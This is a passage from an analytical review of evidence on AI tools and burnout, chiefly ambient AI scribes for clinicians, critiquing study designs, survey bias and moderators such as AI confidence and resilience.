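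Baek and Cha's 2025 trial, also in the review, tested an app that uses AI to tailor support to individual nurses with burnout. The reviewers count it as evidence on assistive AI, but the nurses didn't use AI to do their work, so the trial can't show whether AI at work reduces burnout.

### What before-and-after studies add

Many studies of AI scribes survey clinicians before and after they start using one, with no comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) covers clinicians in six American health systems, and *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers one system in California. *Physicians embrace AI note taking technology* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a larger study of 1,430 clinicians at the Mass General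 Brigham and Emory health systems.

| Study | Clinicians with burnout data | Time between surveys | Change in burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 186 | 30 days | From 51.9% to 38.8% |
| Stults and colleagues | 57 | About three months | From 42.1% to 35.1%, not significant |
| Mass General Brigham, part of the larger study | About 30% of 873 | 42 days | Down 21.2 percentage points |

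Olson and colleagues included 263 clinicians, but one health system didn't ask about burnout, so the main result comes from 186. They report 74% lower odds of burnout, which sounds much larger than a fall of 13 percentage points. The raw odds changed as follows:

before = 0.519 / 0.481 ≈ 1.08

after = 0.388 / 0.612 ≈ 0.63

ratio = 0.63 / 1.08 ≈ 0.59

The odds of burnout fell by about 41% for the group as a whole. The 74% comes from a model that gives each clinician their own starting level and estimates how one person's odds change. The group figure is smaller because many people are so far above or below the threshold for burnout that even a large change in their odds doesn't move them across it.

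The threshold for burnout was low, since clinicians met it by choosing an answer that said they were beginning to burn out and had at least one symptom. With a stricter definition, severe burnout fell from 18.4% to 12.2%.

The survey also made it easy to give a favourable answer. It was not anonymous, and the scribe's vendor, Abridge, distributed it at five of the six health systems. In the second survey, questions about writing notes began with "With Abridge". Clinicians who wanted to keep the tool also had a reason to rate it favourably.

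The smaller study by Stults and colleagues doesn't contradict this result, although its fall in burnout was not statistically significant. The number of clinicians with burnout fell from 24 to 20, a drop of 7 percentage points, which is within Olson and colleagues' plausible range of 6.5 to 19.7. With only 57 people, Stults and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. They may also have overstated the benefit, because when people withdrew or rarely used the scribe, they gave those people's licences to new participants. They worked at Sutter Health, which was an investor in Abridge.

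In the study with the largest fall in burnout, most users did not answer the follow-up surveys. At Mass General Brigham, about 30% answered after 42 days and 22% after 84 days. At Emory, only 11% answered after 60 days. (Gong and colleagues report a 62% response rate for this study, about twice the highest of these figures.) Suppose 50 of 100 clinicians have burnout both before and after getting a scribe. If all of them answer the first survey, but only 10 of those with burnout and 20 of the others answer the second, burnout will seem to fall from 50% to 33%. Comparing each person's two answers would prevent this error, but people who liked the scribe might still be more likely to reply.

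Some studies found no clear change. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no significant change in burnout symptoms in one medical group, and *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes two earlier studies that found no significant overall change.

Gong and colleagues pooled three studies of exhaustion and found an average fall of 0.35 points, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.58. They describe all their pooled studies as studies of scribes, but one of these three tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. They rated their certainty that scribes reduce burnout as low. That seems fair for scribes in general, though the Wisconsin trial is good evidence that a scribe helps clinicians who want one.

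### Why would a scribe help?

Scribes don't save enough time to explain the fall in burnout. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study comparing more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on notes, a 10% reduction, and their use of the record system outside working hours didn't differ significantly. The senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, thought the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. In the trial comparing two scribes with usual care, DAX users became less exhausted even though their time on notes hardly changed.

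Clinicians often believe they save more time than they do. In the medical group where burnout didn't change, frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Yet most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. In California, the share of clinicians who said they spent an hour or less a week on notes outside clinic hours rose from 14% to 54%, but the record system showed no fall in after-hours activity. The clinicians may have misjudged the time, or finished their notes earlier and used the evening for other tasks in the system.

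Mental effort changed much more. Clinicians in the California study rated the mental demand of writing notes at 12.2 out of 20 before the scribe and 6.3 after it. The share who felt able to give patients their undivided attention rose from 58% to 93%. One clinician wrote, "I go home happy." A doctor who doesn't have to remember every detail for the notes can listen properly, even if the appointment is no shorter. However, these ratings also come from people who knew they were trying a new tool and may have expected it to help.

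Clinicians still have to check the notes, which takes effort. In California, notes became about 5% longer while clinicians spent about 15% less time on them, so they had more text to check in less time. In the trial that compared AI with usual care, physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

Employers could also fill the saved time with more appointments, as happened with other AI tools that increased workloads. In the large comparison study, clinicians with scribes saw only half a patient more per week. If each visit took 30 minutes, that would use 15 of the roughly 80 minutes they saved. Clinicians therefore seem to have kept some of the time saved, at least so far.

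### When AI adds to the work

Other medical AI tools have had mixed effects on workload. The studies Gong and colleagues reviewed suggest a tool helps most when it takes over a task or simplifies a decision that the clinician has to make anyway. When 162 physicians could use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, their average task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 points, and their exhaustion also fell. In a simulation, a tool that guided paediatricians through treatment decisions nearly halved their mental demand.

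A tool that adds a result or an alert can increase strain. Radiologists who used AI to detect possible prostate cancer took 23.1 minutes per scan instead of 15.7, and their workload didn't fall. When a children's emergency department introduced AI that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, workload rose from 43 to 57 points. These tools may still be worth using if they save lives, but an employer shouldn't introduce them as a remedy for burnout.

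Decision support can also make clinicians feel better about their work. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated their wellbeing at 4.7 out of 6 for assessments with AI support and 3.8 for those with ordinary referral information. The questions covered feelings about the assessments, such as confidence and stress, so they don't show whether the clinicians were less burnt out in general.

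A tool can relieve one group of workers at the expense of another. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, argues that AI tends to move work from writing to checking, and possibly from doctors to nurses and assistants. The paper is a framework for future research, but the scribe studies could miss such a transfer because they mostly survey the doctors who use the tool.

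After the Wisconsin trial, the health system gave AI scribes to hundreds more clinicians. The number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Some of the human scribes presumably lost work, but a survey of doctors would not show how the change affected them.

An AI scribe may not reduce a doctor's work if it replaces a human scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes for each adult patient with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one.

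### Confidence, resilience and support

Workers who are confident that they can learn and use AI seem to find it less stressful. Fang and colleagues report that in Kim and Lee's 2024 survey of South Korean professionals, AI adoption was linked to burnout through job stress, but this link was weaker among people with more of this confidence (AI self-efficacy).

Invented numbers show how such a moderator works. Suppose the coefficient from AI adoption to stress is 0.30 for a worker of average confidence and falls by 0.15 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Suppose also that the coefficient from stress to burnout is 0.40. If *W* is the worker's confidence in standard deviations above the average, the indirect effect is

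(0.30 − 0.15*W*) × 0.40

The effect is therefore 0.18 for a worker whose confidence is one standard deviation below average, 0.12 for a worker with average confidence and 0.06 for a worker one standard deviation above average. A course that raised everyone's confidence by half a standard deviation would reduce the average effect by a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.09.

In the survey by Chuang and colleagues, by contrast, confidence with AI didn't weaken the link between technostress and its harmful effects. Both findings could be right, because Kim and Lee looked at the effects of adopting AI, while Chuang and colleagues looked at the effects of the stress it caused. Confidence may help prevent a new tool from becoming stressful but do less for someone already struggling with it. If so, employers should offer training before they introduce the tool.

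Confidence may also result from good working conditions. Someone whose employer chose a simple tool and allowed time to learn it will probably be confident and relaxed. A confidence-building course might do very little for the same person if they had a worse tool and no time to learn it.

Resilience, the capacity to recover from setbacks, shows a similar pattern. Jin and colleagues (2024) found that AI awareness was less strongly linked to poorer wellbeing, through job stress, in more resilient workers. In another study in the review, the link between AI awareness and job insecurity was weaker among people with more career resilience. But resilience questionnaires often include questions about coping well with stress, so these findings are partly circular. They also don't show that a course can make people more resilient.

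Evidence that employers' support protects workers is no stronger. Fang and colleagues list organisational support among the conditions that change AI's effects, citing the survey of Chinese university teachers described earlier. But that survey tested support as a mediator, not as something that weakens the link between AI awareness and burnout. To show that support protects teachers, researchers would need to find that this link is weaker among those who feel well supported. Gallup's finding that frequent AI users worried less about losing their jobs if they felt respected at work is closer to such a test, but it doesn't concern burnout.

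Workplace culture may matter too. One study in the review found a stronger link between awareness of job automation and job insecurity in organisations with an authoritarian culture, perhaps because staff who can't question a decision expect the worst from it. Transparent algorithms, discussed earlier for gig workers, might help for a similar reason.

A survey of 320 workers in healthcare and information technology found less burnout and better wellbeing where employers provided training, personalised the system and gave feedback. Because the survey took place only once, it cannot establish that these measures caused the difference, and employers that provide good training may also offer reasonable hours and competent managers. Another study in the review found that informal learning could add to the demands on workers as well as to their resources, which fits the experience of interviewees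 who had to study AI in their free time.

None of the three randomised studies in the review separately tested training in AI, a say in how the employer introduces it, or a redesigned job. The Wisconsin trial required practitioners to complete training before using the scribe and let them decide when to use it, so its result reflects the combination of the tool, the training and that freedom. Practitioners used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes. An employer that imposed the same software without training, on staff who didn't want it, might get a different result. The results for Chinese radiologists who disliked AI, discussed earlier, also suggest this.

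### Changing the worker or changing the job

Employers can try to help workers handle strain, or they can remove some of the demands that cause it. Baek and Cha's trial shows that the first approach can work, at least for a while. They randomly assigned 120 nurses to three groups and measured burnout over four weeks, and nobody dropped out. Among nurses who received AI-tailored support, personal burnout fell from 67.5 to 44.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and burnout from dealing with patients fell from 62.6 to 42.0.

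These are large improvements, but the nurses returned to the same wards with the same number of patients. If understaffing caused the burnout, it might come back once the nurses stopped using the app. The trial was too short to show whether this happened. It also wasn't about stress from AI, so it can't show whether similar support would help a translator who expects a machine to replace her.

The case for helping the worker is partly practical, because people can take confidence and new skills to their next job and don't have to wait for their employer to act. Even a good employer can't stop AI from improving, so it can't remove every reason for worry. Support may be the only option for someone whose whole occupation is at risk.

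However, this approach gives extra work to the people under most strain. A developer who already checks AI code until 7 p.m. may find a resilience course to be one more demand. Her employer could instead count checking as part of her workload, or assign her fewer features during the first month with a new tool. Those changes would also help colleagues who lack confidence or don't want to discuss their stress.

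The scribe trials are evidence for changing the job, because the tool took over a task and clinicians didn't have to become more resilient. They don't show that other changes, such as lower targets or protected time for learning, would work as well. Their effects also aren't directly comparable with those of the nurses' app, because the trials measured burnout on different scales and in different kinds of staff.

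A trial that tested both approaches together would be more useful. Researchers can run a trial while an employer is introducing new technology. Spilg, Kuk and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of Stress Management and Resilience Training (SMART) on academic physicians*, randomly assigned 40 physicians to resilience training or a control group while their hospital introduced a new information system. With 20 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of the Wisconsin scribe.

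An employer with more staff could randomly assign them to four groups: AI training, a lighter workload during the rollout, both, or neither. Half of the participants would receive each measure, so the researchers could use everyone's data to test both. About 350 workers would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations from either measure. The employer would need more people if it assigned whole teams together, because colleagues share managers and deadlines.
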